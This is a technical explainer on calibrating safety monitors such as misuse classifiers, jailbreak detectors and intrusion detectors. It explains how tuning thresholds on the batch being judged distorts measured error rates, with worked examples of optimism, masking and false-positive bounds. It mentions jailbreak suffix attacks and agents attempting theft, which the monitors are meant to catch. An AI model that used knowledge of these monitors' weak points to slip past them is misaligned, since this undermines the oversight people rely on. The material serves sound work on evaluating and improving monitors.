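# Transductive calibration of safety monitors: how tuning on the inputs being judged changes measured reliability

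## What it means to tune a monitor on the inputs it judges

A safety monitor is a classifier, anomaly detector or grader that scores each item and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The items may be chatbot conversations, an AI agent's actions, network connections or posts on a platform. Before a monitor goes into use, its developers calibrate it by using data to set the threshold or the mapping from scores to probabilities. Some developers use older data, while others use the same items the monitor will then judge. In the second case, the error rates they measure may not hold for later items.

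Suppose a team runs a misuse classifier on a chatbot. On Monday evening, the team tries several thresholds on the day's 10,000 conversations, keeps the one with the best results, and reports the classifier's error rates on those same conversations. On Tuesday, the classifier uses that threshold on new traffic. People who rely on the classifier need to know its error rates on the new traffic. How close those are to the reported rates depends on what information the team used to choose the threshold and on whether Tuesday's users behave like Monday's.

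A monitor's deployment batch is the set of real inputs it has to judge. In an inductive protocol, the team fixes everything about the monitor before running it on the batch used to score it. In a transductive protocol, the team fits some part of the monitor with access to that batch. The Monday procedure is transductive, but it would have been inductive if the team had set the threshold on Sunday's traffic and scored the monitor on Monday's.

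### From scores to flags

Say that reviewers later read all of Monday's conversations and find 100 harmful ones. The counts below are invented.

| Classifier's score | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 80 | 99 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 15 | 891 |
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 8,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 179 conversations. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign conversations it flags, is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Its detection rate (also called recall or true-positive rate), the share of harmful conversations it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 80 out of 179, or 45%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, is 0.57. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the detection rate to 95%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 10% and reduces precision to 9%.

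Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the batch. If 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations were harmful, and the classifier's 80% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate were unchanged, precision would be 90% and F1 would be 0.85. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) leaves out F1 for this reason, since misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. The paper reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

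AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. In the table it is about 0.96, counting a tie within a band as half. Tuning the threshold cannot change AUROC, but tuning that alters the scores can. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK, a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that compares a prompt's internal representations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. On the model Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against one family of attacks that append an adversarial suffix. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it detected 11% of that family. When the actual false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11% to 100%. Sampling error in the threshold alone can shift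 the false-positive rate by that much.

Teams usually set a threshold from a false-positive budget, α. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, the team takes a set C of benign items, computes each item's score s(x), and sets the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With α = 0.01, one benign item in a hundred scores above τ. The method needs no harmful examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a version of this method on benign validation records, which makes the procedure inductive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares classifiers after calibrating each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real user conversations. This calibration fixes the refusal rate on WildChat in advance, but the rate on other traffic would have to be measured.

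### Vapnik's argument for transduction

The term "transduction" comes from learning theory, where it means inference from particular observed cases to other particular cases without a general rule in between. Vladimir Vapnik, who worked on the idea from the 1970s, argued in a chapter of Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) that someone with a particular problem to solve should not first take on "a more general (and therefore worse-posed) problem". For example, a team that needs labels for 10,000 given conversations does not need a rule for every possible conversation. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, by Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, describes the standard route as an inductive step, from the data to a function, followed by a deductive step, from the function to its values at the points of interest. It argues that, with limited data, the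 inductive step involves estimating more than the task requires.

Once the inputs are known, classifiers that give all of them the same labels can be treated as one. With n inputs and two possible labels, at most 2ⁿ distinct classifiers remain, however rich the original family was. The learner can rank these before looking at any label, for instance by how wide a gap each leaves between the two classes, which the unlabelled inputs help reveal. It can then choose the highest-ranked classifier that fits the labelled examples.

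Vapnik formalised this in two settings, which Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir restate in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (2004).

The fixed-pool setting starts with a pool of m + u items and makes no assumption about where they came from. The learner receives labels for m items drawn at random without replacement, and must label the other u. The draw is the only source of randomness. For example, a team might send a random 500 of Monday's 10,000 conversations to human reviewers, then use the reviewers' labels and the text of the remaining 9,500 to decide which of the 9,500 to flag.

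In the two-sample setting, the labelled training set and the test batch come independently from the same distribution, and the learner receives the test inputs without their labels. Last month's labelled conversations and Monday's unlabelled ones would fit this setting if the traffic has not changed in between. Vapnik proved that if a bound on the difference between training and test error holds with some probability for every fixed pool, it holds with the same probability for two independent samples. Theorists therefore mostly work with the fixed pool.

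In both settings the target is the error on the given test items. In *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009) write that "no other test example is ever considered". Yang (2026), in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, contrasts this with the inductive target, which is the expected loss on future observations. A sound transductive guarantee for Monday's batch therefore does not extend to Tuesday's without an added assumption that connects the two.

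Whether transduction is easier than induction is less clear than Vapnik's maxim suggests. Derbeko and colleagues knew of no formal result showing that it is, though they called an advantage plausible. Chapelle and colleagues found an advantage in experiments on Boston house prices. Over 100 random splits into 481 training and 25 test observations, their transductive method had a lower error than ridge regression, the inductive method it was built on, and its error fell further as the test set grew. (The transductive method has an extra parameter, and the paper gives the value used in these runs but no procedure for choosing it.) For families of binary classifiers with finite VC dimension d, a measure of how rich the family is, Yang gives d/m as the order of the best achievable worst-case transductive error with m training examples, provided that some member of the family is always right and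 the test batch is at least as large as the training set. The best inductive rate is of the same order, so any advantage beyond a constant factor has to come from structure in the particular data, such as harmful items that form their own cluster.

### Four kinds of access

Vapnik's learner receives the test inputs but no other information about the test items. Teams that tune monitors often use additional or different information, and published work uses "transductive" for several of these practices.

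Input access means tuning on the batch's inputs without their true labels. Many anomaly detectors work this way by design. The local outlier factor, for example, scores an item by how sparse its neighbourhood is compared with those of nearby items. In its original form, the neighbours come from the same batch. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) lists seven such methods that were originally transductive and adapts them to an inductive protocol, training them on normal data only. A chatbot team has input access when it sets its threshold at the top 2% of Monday's scores. Input access can bias the measured score even without labels.

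With base-rate access, the team also knows what share of the batch is harmful. If it knows that 1% of Monday's conversations are harmful, it can flag the 100 highest scores and stop. Teams running deployed monitors rarely know this share, so they often assume it is the same as in older data. Vapnik's chapter in Chapelle and colleagues describes a constraint of this kind for transductive support vector machines. The assumption can fail. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) reports a set of network logs in which 12.5% of connections were malicious in the validation period and 0.6% in the test period. If a team relied on the older share and flagged the top 12.5% of the test period, at most one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

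Label access covers any tuning that uses the batch's true labels, including the choice of a threshold or of a model version. PIKACHU, an intrusion detector that Zhao and Hassan re-examined, picks its threshold using the labelled connections on which it is then scored. They call this "transductive thresholding", although those labels are hidden in Vapnik's settings. Milder forms are easy to overlook. For example, *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026), a proposal for giving network priority to AI agents' traffic, picks one of two classifiers by its AUROC on held-out data and then reports that same AUROC, noting that it is "mildly optimistic". The candidates scored 0.952 and 0.947, so the choice could hardly matter there, though it might have with fifty candidates.

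A monitor can also gain from same-source access, which means tuning on labelled items from the same dataset or attack family as the batch, but not on the batch's own items. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts in MTK's reference bank with prompts in the style of the suffix attack, none of them from the evaluation set. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while a control replacement with ordinary harmful prompts left it at 0.2%. Average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same intervention lowered detection of the suffix attack from 44% to 32%. A score with same-source access is a fair estimate for attacks of the known family, but provides little evidence about how well the monitor would detect a new family.

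### Optimism and the protocol gap

Two comparisons can show that access to the batch made a difference, and studies often conflate them. Optimism is a monitor's score on the batch it was tuned on minus its score on fresh data of the same kind. The protocol gap is the difference between the scores of two monitors on the same items, one tuned with access to the batch and one without.

An invented example shows how they differ. Three versions of the misuse classifier each flag 1% of benign conversations, and the table gives their detection rates. The fitting uses only the conversations' text, and reviewers add labels afterwards for scoring.

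| Version | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the week before | 70% | 70% |
| Fitted to Monday's inputs, then frozen | 80% | 72% |
| Refitted to each day's inputs | 80% | 80% |

On Monday the protocol gap is 10 points, the difference between 80% and 70%. This is a real gain, since the fitted version flagged ten more of every hundred harmful conversations than the older one did, without using any labels from the batch. If Tuesday's traffic is of the same kind, the optimism of the Monday-fitted version is 8 points, the drop from 80% to 72%. Someone who saw only that drop might conclude that the gain was an illusion, while someone who saw only the 10-point gap might expect 80% from a classifier that will deliver 72%.

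Optimism in the strict sense assumes that the old and new items are "of the same kind", or exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them was equally likely. Real traffic often changes from one day to the next, and such a difference between the tuning data and later data is called distribution shift. A team can separate the two effects by setting aside a random half of Monday's conversations before tuning. Suppose the classifier detects 80% of the harmful conversations in the half used for tuning, 76% in the half set aside and 60% on Tuesday. Then 4 percentage points of the drop are optimism and 16 are shift. An inductive protocol removes the 4 points from the reported score, but it addresses the 16 only if the test items also come from a later period than the tuning data.

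Published comparisons are seldom this clean. Pramod and colleagues measured how often a monitor's first flag falls between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. With thresholds chosen on the evaluation set, most monitors scored between 0.14 and 0.50 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. When the researchers set the thresholds on held-out calibration data instead, the scores of monitors built on the model Gemma fell by about 0.12 on average. This is a protocol gap, since it compares two thresholds on one benchmark, and it is large relative to the scores. Zhao and Hassan's comparison for PIKACHU is harder to interpret. The original version is tuned and scored on the whole period after training, while their inductive version is tuned on the first half of that period and scored on the second. On one dataset, the inductive version's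 detection rate was 66 points lower. Both the loss of label access and a change in the attacks between the halves may have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated with this design.

### Refitted and frozen monitors

The right score depends on how the team will use the monitor. In the invented table, the version frozen after Monday and the version refitted each day give the same scores and flags on Monday, but they are different systems. Vapnik's chapter describes an example of the refitted kind, software that reads all the digits of a postal code together so that it can adapt to the writer's handwriting, then builds a new rule for the next envelope. It would be odd to test this software by applying one envelope's rule to another, or to quote its accuracy for a product that learned one person's handwriting and then stopped learning.

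A team that refits its monitor on every batch needs to test that whole procedure on many past batches. For each one, the team refits the monitor using only the information that would have been available at the time, then scores its flags on that same batch against labels collected later. This transductive score is the proper estimate, and an inductive one would understate the system's performance. To test a frozen monitor, the team tunes it once and scores it on later batches without further changes. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) follows this pattern, choosing a threshold on a labelled validation split and applying it unchanged to the test data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise treats keeping test-period information out of calibration as a necessary control when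 comparing detector designs.

The defence of transductive scores therefore holds only when the monitor is tuned on information the team will have again at every refit. Once a batch is complete, the team always has the inputs but not their true labels. If it already had the labels for Monday's conversations, it would not need the monitor's flags. Zhao and Hassan recommend reporting a threshold fitted to test labels as an oracle setting, a best case that no operator can reach.

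Even legitimate refitting delays detection. A monitor that needs all of Monday's traffic cannot flag a conversation until Monday is over. That delay may be acceptable for a weekly audit or a queue of accounts awaiting human review, but not for blocking an agent in the middle of a theft, since, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall data once it has left. A monitor that has to act within seconds must run on settings from earlier traffic, so the frozen score is the relevant one for that use.

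## When unlabelled access to the batch biases the measured score

A team that tunes a monitor on a batch's inputs, without the labels, might expect its error rates on that batch to remain trustworthy. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, supports that expectation in its discussion of cross-validation, in which an analyst repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits a model to the rest and scores it on the part set aside. The book says that any selection of features using the labels must happen inside this loop, but that label-free steps can happen outside it, such as keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50 samples. Because that step ignores the labels, they write, "it does not give the predictors an unfair advantage".

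Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, quote this passage and show that it is wrong in general. In their setup, a preprocessing step uses the inputs of all n training items and m validation items to produce a transformation, such as subtracting the mean. A learner then fits a predictor to the transformed training items and their labels. They define the bias as the expected error on the validation items minus the expected error on new items from the same distribution, with the same transformation and predictor for both. This is optimism with the sign reversed, because it counts errors, so a negative bias means that the validation error is too low.

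If the transformation were fitted on the training items alone, the validation items would be as new to the predictor as any future item, and the bias would be zero. When the validation inputs are also used to fit it, the transformed validation items no longer have the same distribution as transformed new items. For example, in mean-centring, each item pulls the estimated mean slightly towards itself, so it ends up closer to zero than a new item would.

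### Benign items look more normal than they should

In a simple example, an anomaly monitor uses one feature, and benign items follow a Gaussian distribution with a known standard deviation of 1. The team estimates the centre by averaging ten benign items, and the monitor flags anything more than 1.96 away from that estimate. If the monitor used the true centre, it would flag 5% of benign items.

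For one of the ten fitted items, the distance from the average is 0.9 times its own value minus 0.1 times the sum of the other nine, so the variance of that distance is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9. The threshold is therefore 1.96/√0.9 = 2.07 standard deviations out, and the false-positive rate is 3.9%. A new item is independent of the average, so the variance of its distance is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The threshold is then only 1.87 standard deviations out, and the false-positive rate is 6.2%. For n fitted items, the two variances are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n. With 1,000 items, the rates are 4.99% and 5.01%, which are indistinguishable in practice.

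With many features, a few hundred items are no longer enough. A common anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄), where x̄ is the estimated mean and S is the estimated covariance matrix. It measures how far an item lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the team knew the true mean and covariance of p = 50 Gaussian features, the average D² of benign items would be 50.

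Suppose instead that the team estimates both from n = 200 benign items. For each of these items, D² equals the trace of S⁻¹(x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ, and by the definition of S the matrices (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ add up to (n − 1)S. The 200 values of D² therefore add up to (n − 1)p, and their average is p(n − 1)/n = 49.75. This holds for any data, Gaussian or not, so an average close to p on the fitted batch is no evidence that the fit is good.

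For a new item, x − x̄ is independent of S and has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, where Σ is the true covariance. For Gaussian data, a standard result is that S⁻¹ averages (n − 1)/(n − p − 2) times Σ⁻¹. The expected distance is then p(1 + 1/n)(n − 1)/(n − p − 2), or 67.6. S has 1,275 distinct entries to estimate from 200 items. In some directions those items vary less than the population does by chance, and the distance formula divides a new item's deviation in those directions by too small a number.

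The table applies the same formulas to other sample sizes. The false-positive rates are for a fixed threshold of 67.5, which would flag 5% of benign items if the mean and covariance were known. They come from the exact distributions of D² for Gaussian data, which are a scaled beta distribution for fitted items and a scaled F distribution for new ones.

| Items fitted | Average D², fitted items | Average D², new items | False positives, fitted | False positives, new |
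|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 104.2 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 200 | 49.8 | 67.6 | 2.5% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 4.9% | 5.3% |

A team that fitted this monitor to 200 items and checked it on the same items would think its threshold slightly too cautious, and would then flag nearly half of all new benign traffic. (Setting the threshold from the fitted items' own distances would not help, and adds a sampling error of its own.)

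The same mismatch can make a useless monitor look useful. Suppose the team reuses its 200 fitted items as the benign part of a test and adds harmful items from outside the fit. If the harmful items had the same distribution as the benign ones, the true AUROC would be 0.5, but the measured AUROC would be about 0.84 because the fitted items average 50 and the harmful items average 68. This requires slightly more than input access, since someone has to know which items are benign, but it doesn't require knowing what harm looks like.

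### The sign of the bias

The anomaly monitor above flags too few of the benign items it was fitted to, so its measured false-positive rate is too low. In Moscovich and Rosset's main example, validation instead makes the model look worse than it is. They simulated data with 100 or 1,000 features, four of them on a larger scale than the rest, and a response that was a random linear combination of all the features. In preprocessing, they kept the eight features with the highest variance across the training and validation items combined, then fitted a linear regression to between 15 and 45 training items (20 to 150 with 1,000 features). The validation error, averaged over a million runs, was higher than the error on new data in every configuration, and the relative gap was larger for features with heavy-tailed distributions.

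The bias arises because a feature is more likely to be selected if the validation items happen to have extreme values on it. Validation items therefore have larger values on the selected features than new items do, and those values multiply any error in the fitted coefficients. The bias can lead to a wrong choice of model. In the heavy-tailed case with 100 features and 20 to 25 training items, the regression had a higher validation error than a null model that always predicts zero, but it outperformed the null model on new data.

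Moscovich and Rosset analyse a simplified version with one selected feature and one validation item. They prove that the bias goes to zero as the training set grows while the number of features p stays fixed. If p grows while the training set stays at n items, the bias grows without limit, approaching p/n.

Their second example merges rare categories, as a monitor might do with unusual file types or web domains. Each of C equally common categories has its own mean response. Preprocessing merges every category that appears fewer than twice in the combined training and validation data, and the model predicts zero for merged categories. With n training items, one validation item and no noise, the bias is −(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ, which is always negative. The validation item counts towards its own category, so that category needs only one appearance among the training items to avoid being merged, while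 a new item's category needs two appearances in the combined data. With 20 categories and 20 training items, their formulas give a mean squared error of 0.36 on validation and 0.72 on new data. With 100 training items the gap falls to 0.03. In simulations with a cut-off of four appearances, the sign of the bias depended on the amount of noise and the size of the validation set.

In the third example, the preprocessing step divides each feature by its standard deviation before a Lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients. A validation item with an extreme value raises the feature's estimated standard deviation. The rescaled feature then needs a larger coefficient, which the penalty shrinks further, and the resulting error is largest for items with extreme values. With 5 features, the validation error was too high at every training size tested. The bias is also provably positive for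 a simplified, noise-free Lasso. With 10,000 features, the simulated bias was not always positive.

In all three examples the bias vanishes as the sample grows and everything else stays fixed, but this does not hold for all preprocessing. Moscovich and Rosset give a counterexample, a transformation that leaves every item in the dataset unchanged and sends any other input to one fixed point. If the response equals a standard Gaussian input, linear regression then has zero validation error at every sample size, while its mean squared error on new data is at least 1. A useful bound therefore has to restrict the preprocessing. They suggest requiring that the transformation converge to a fixed one as data accumulate, as centring and scaling do, and that small changes in the inputs have little effect on the learner. Some real detectors come close to the counterexample. If a monitor scores each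 item by its distance to the nearest stored item, and the fitted items are themselves in the store, every fitted item scores zero.

### Harmful items in the fitted batch

So far the monitor has been fitted only to benign items. A real deployment batch also contains some harmful items, which distort the estimate of what is normal.

Suppose the one-feature monitor, with its known standard deviation of 1, again estimates its centre from ten items, one of which is harmful. The harmful item comes from a distribution centred 2.5 above or below the benign centre, with equal probability. It pulls the estimated centre towards itself by a tenth of its distance. The monitor detects 62% of such items when they were in the fitted batch. The same frozen monitor detects 69% of new harmful items, half of which are on the other side. Its false-positive rate is 4.6% on the batch and 6.9% on new items. Measuring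 on the batch therefore makes the monitor look better on false positives and worse on detection than it is on new items.

The distortion is greater when the team also estimates the spread from the batch, because extreme items widen the normal range. The blog Statistics By Jim notes that the maximum z-score (distance from the mean in standard deviations) in a batch of n items is (n − 1)/√n. A batch reaches this maximum when n − 1 items equal zero and one equals a positive number a. The mean is then a/n and the standard deviation is a/√n, so a cancels and its size doesn't affect the z-score. For ten items the maximum is 2.85, so a monitor that flags z-scores above 3 can never flag anything in a batch that small.

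Large batches have the same problem when the harmful items resemble one another. Suppose 10% of a very large batch comes from one attack, centred 6 standard deviations from the benign mean. A monitor fitted to older benign traffic and set to flag beyond 3 standard deviations would detect 99.9% of the attack. Fitting the monitor to the batch itself gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2.06, which raises the upper threshold to 6.8 and reduces detection to 22%, a protocol gap of −78 points. Optimism is almost zero, since the monitor fitted to the batch and then frozen would do just as badly on new traffic with the same mix. Moving the attack further out does not help much, because the z-score of a tight cluster that makes up a share ε of the batch cannot exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), which is exactly the threshold of 3 when ε is 10%.

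Statisticians call this masking. GraphPad's *The problem of masking* demonstrates it with Grubbs' test, which checks whether the most extreme value in a sample is an outlier. The test finds the single outlier in a small dataset, but when a second point is changed to be an outlier too, it finds neither. The US standards agency NIST warns that masking can occur when an analyst tests for fewer outliers than the data contain.

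One remedy in the NIST handbook is the generalized ESD test. It removes the most extreme item, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this until it has removed r items. The number of outliers is then the largest number of removals at which the test statistic exceeds its critical value, so masking at an early step does not stop the search. The analyst has to choose r, the maximum number of outliers, in advance. This amounts to guessing the base rate, and masking returns if the guess is too low.

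### How large the effect is in practice

Scientists often preprocess all their data before cross-validating. Moscovich and Rosset looked at papers in *Science* from January 2017 to July 2018 and found 20 that cross-validated a predictive model. Seven of the 20 had first preprocessed the whole dataset without using the labels. Three filtered categories by how often they occurred, two standardised features, one cut a continuous variable at its percentiles, and one computed principal components. Nobody measured how much this preprocessing changed the seven papers' results.

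Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on ordinary tabular data and found it very small. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran cross-validation with and without various kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets, which had a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features. Scaling features or removing outliers using all the data changed AUROC by less than 0.001, and computing principal components that way changed it by 0.001. Combining scaling, encoding and principal components lowered it by 0.007. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores, which uses labels, raised AUROC by 0.040. When Roth cut larger datasets down to 50 rows, scaling on all the data raised AUROC by 0.005, but the increase was close to zero with 200 rows or more.

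*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Scaling on all the data changed AUROC by −0.01 percentage points on average, and filling in missing values with overall medians changed it by −0.11. Three kinds of leakage that used test labels or copied test items into the training set raised AUROC by 1.5 to 2.4 points. Pretraining a language model on unlabelled test text has also shown no inflation of the measured score.

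These results fit the formulas above. Roth's median dataset has about 100 rows per feature, against four in the 200-item Mahalanobis example. Both studies offer only limited reassurance about monitors, because they report AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of scores. If every new item scores higher than the fitted ones did, AUROC on new data can stay the same while a fixed threshold flags far more benign traffic. Both studies also measured protocol gaps, and neither scored the preprocessed model on fresh data. Moscovich and Rosset point out that a study of gene-expression data by Hornung and colleagues (2015) has the same limit. It found that computing principal components on all the data made cross-validation too optimistic relative to computing them on the training items only.

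A large protocol gap can occur with hardly any optimism. Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu (2026), in *fastml*, simulated ten sites with 100 observations each. The only predictor was a useful signal with a standard deviation of 1 plus a site offset with a standard deviation of 5. They tested on each site in turn, training on the other nine. AUROC averaged 0.809 when they standardised each site using its own unlabelled data, and 0.651 when they normalised using only the training sites.

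They present the difference as inflation from leakage into the training data, but their published code standardises each site using only that site's rows, so nothing from the held-out site reaches the training data. The higher figure is roughly what a hospital could expect at a new site if it first collected 100 unlabelled observations there and used them to centre the data, while a site with no such observations should expect the lower figure.

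Moscovich and Rosset recommend a simple remedy for optimistic scores, which is to treat every preprocessing step as part of the learning algorithm by learning it from the training items and then applying it unchanged to the validation items. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, gives the same advice for scaling, computing principal components and filling in missing values. This advice suits frozen monitors but not monitors that a team refits on every batch.

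### What transductive learning theory guarantees

Transductive theory is concerned with error on the given batch, so bias in Moscovich and Rosset's sense does not count as an error there. In *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning*, Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft (2014) study a learner that cannot compute its error on the u unlabelled items, so it picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the m labelled ones. They bound how much worse that rule can be on the batch than the best rule in the family.

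Vapnik's first general bound, from 1982, had no closed formula, so analysts had to compute it case by case. Later general bounds mostly shrank in proportion to 1/√min(u, m). Tolstikhin and colleagues gave the first general bounds that can shrink faster without assuming that some rule in the family is always right. They considered only rules whose losses differ little from those of the best rule.

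Yang gives a sharper bound than earlier work, and it holds for any split between labelled and unlabelled items. Its confidence term is proportional to 1/min(u, m), where u and m are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled items. This is the transductive counterpart of the best inductive form.

Knowing the test inputs helps in kernel learning, where a rule's predictions depend on a measure of similarity between items. The learner can compute the similarity matrix of all m + u inputs before seeing any test label, and Yang's bound depends on the eigenvalues of that matrix. For any cut-off Q, the bound adds Q(1/u + 1/m) to a term that grows with the sum of the eigenvalues after the first Q. It then uses the Q that gives the smallest total. If the conversations in a batch fall into a few broad types, a few eigenvalues make up nearly all of the sum and the bound is small. The learner can check this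 on the batch itself, without assuming it about the population.

The constants are too large for a team to use the bound as a certificate. If reviewers label 500 of 10,000 conversations and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Yang's explicit constants make the confidence term alone larger than 14 at 95% confidence, although no error rate can exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only with more than 7,000 labelled conversations. The result describes how error shrinks with more data. A team that wants to estimate the error rate on its own batch would do better to label a random sample of it.

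Transduction and induction usually differ little in what they can achieve, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) explain in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*. Transduction is never harder, because an inductive rule can label a batch one item at a time. A learner with n labelled items can also use a transductive method for induction. It hides the labels of about half the items, mixes one new item in among these at random, runs the method on the mixture and keeps the label given to the new item. The new item is exchangeable with the hidden ones, so its expected error equals the transductive error with n/2 labelled and n/2 test items. Induction therefore loses the use of at most about half the labels.

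The second construction fails against adversaries because a transductive guarantee limits only the average error over the batch. An adversary who knows which item is new can concentrate all the permitted error on it. Montasser and colleagues study attackers who alter each test input within set limits, as a jailbreaker might reword a prompt. Their learner sees the altered batch and looks for a rule that labels the training items correctly and, for each altered test item, gives the same answer on every original it could have come from. If a suitable rule exists, the learner's error is at most about d log(2n)/n, where d is the VC dimension. The best inductive guarantee they knew of needed a number of examples exponential in d. The two guarantees are not fully comparable, because theirs requires a rule that withstands a stronger attacker, one allowed changes twice as large when the limit is a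 distance. Even so, seeing the batch could bring a monitor a substantial real gain in this setting.

Moscovich and Rosset's perverse transformation shows why none of these bounds covers a monitor frozen after Monday, even if the traffic does not change. A rule with zero error on the batch satisfies every transductive bound, but it can still give the same answer to every later item. Yang's kernel rules are built from the inputs of the labelled and test items together, so a later item, whose input was not used, is not related to the rules in the same way. Montasser and colleagues' construction does cover later items, but only by rerunning the whole learner for each one, which is a form of refitting. It also requires the new item to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, so a change in the traffic would remove that guarantee too.

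## Thresholds set from the batch, and methods whose error rates stay valid

A team can keep its scoring rule unchanged and use the batch only to set the threshold. This is a mild form of tuning, but it still determines one of the reported error rates in advance.

Suppose a team uses a misuse classifier it finished last month to score 200 benign conversations. It sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score and flags the ten conversations above it, so the measured false-positive rate is 5.0%. The team fixed this rate by choosing the threshold, so it isn't evidence about the classifier. A classifier that produced random numbers would have the same measured rate. The team still needs to know how likely the threshold is to flag the next benign conversation.

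### The rate for the next benign item

If the threshold is set at the (k + 1)th highest of n benign scores with no ties, k of those scores lie strictly above it. A new benign item that is exchangeable with the other n is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds the threshold exactly when it ranks in the top k + 1, so the expected false-positive rate is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

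The true rate for a particular threshold varies around this average. Suppose the benign items are independent draws. For each item, the share of the benign population that scores higher then follows a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate is the (k + 1)th smallest of these n shares, so it has a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. Its mean μ is (k + 1)/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2)). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this distribution to work out how far the rate can differ from its average with a single calibration set.

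| Benign items (n) | Items above the threshold (k) | Measured rate | Expected true rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.33 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.01% | 0.10 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10 points |

On average, the measured rate is too low by less than 1/n, which matters less than the spread. Relative to the mean, the spread is about 1/√(k + 1). This is 30% in both of the first two rows, although the second uses five times as much data, because precision depends on how many benign items lie above the threshold. A team that wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%, to within a tenth of that value, needs about 100 items above the threshold and so about 100,000 benign items. With 200 items and ten above the threshold, about one team in twenty would have a true rate over 8.3%.

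General-purpose bounds give much looser limits than the Beta distribution. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) study a detector that learns what a language model's internal activations look like on safe text and flags unusual ones. They prove that if the threshold is the (1 − q) quantile of m fresh safe examples, then with probability 1 − δ the true rate of flagging safe text is at most q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). For a 1% target, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this limit is 5.3%, while the Beta distribution gives about 1.7%. The difference is partly because the inequality behind their bound covers all thresholds at once and allows tied scores.

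The last row of the table is the rule "flag anything above the highest validation score", which several published intrusion detectors use. Its measured rate on the validation data is always zero. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that the true rate is determined by the amount of validation data, averaging 1/(N + 1) for N validation items. On a million benign test items, a threshold from 1,000 validation items would raise about 1,000 false alarms. The relative spread is close to 100%, and the true rate is more than three times its average about 5% of the time. When Moon and colleagues kept only part of one detector's validation day, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, with the same model and test scores.

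These formulas assume that the scoring rule treats the n items and the new item alike, an assumption that the Mahalanobis monitor in the previous section violates.

### What a fixed alert budget hides

Some teams flag a fixed number of items per batch because their reviewers can read only a limited number. If a team flags the top 100 conversations in each batch of 10,000, the alert rate is always 1%, whichever monitor it uses. The table compares a batch containing 20 attacks with one containing 500. The last row shows a monitor with a threshold fixed in advance, a false-positive rate of 0.8% and a detection rate of 95%.

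| | 20 attacks | 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts under the budget | 100 | 100 |
| Highest possible detection rate | 100% | 20% |
| Highest possible precision | 20% | 100% |
| Alerts from the fixed threshold | 99 | 551 |

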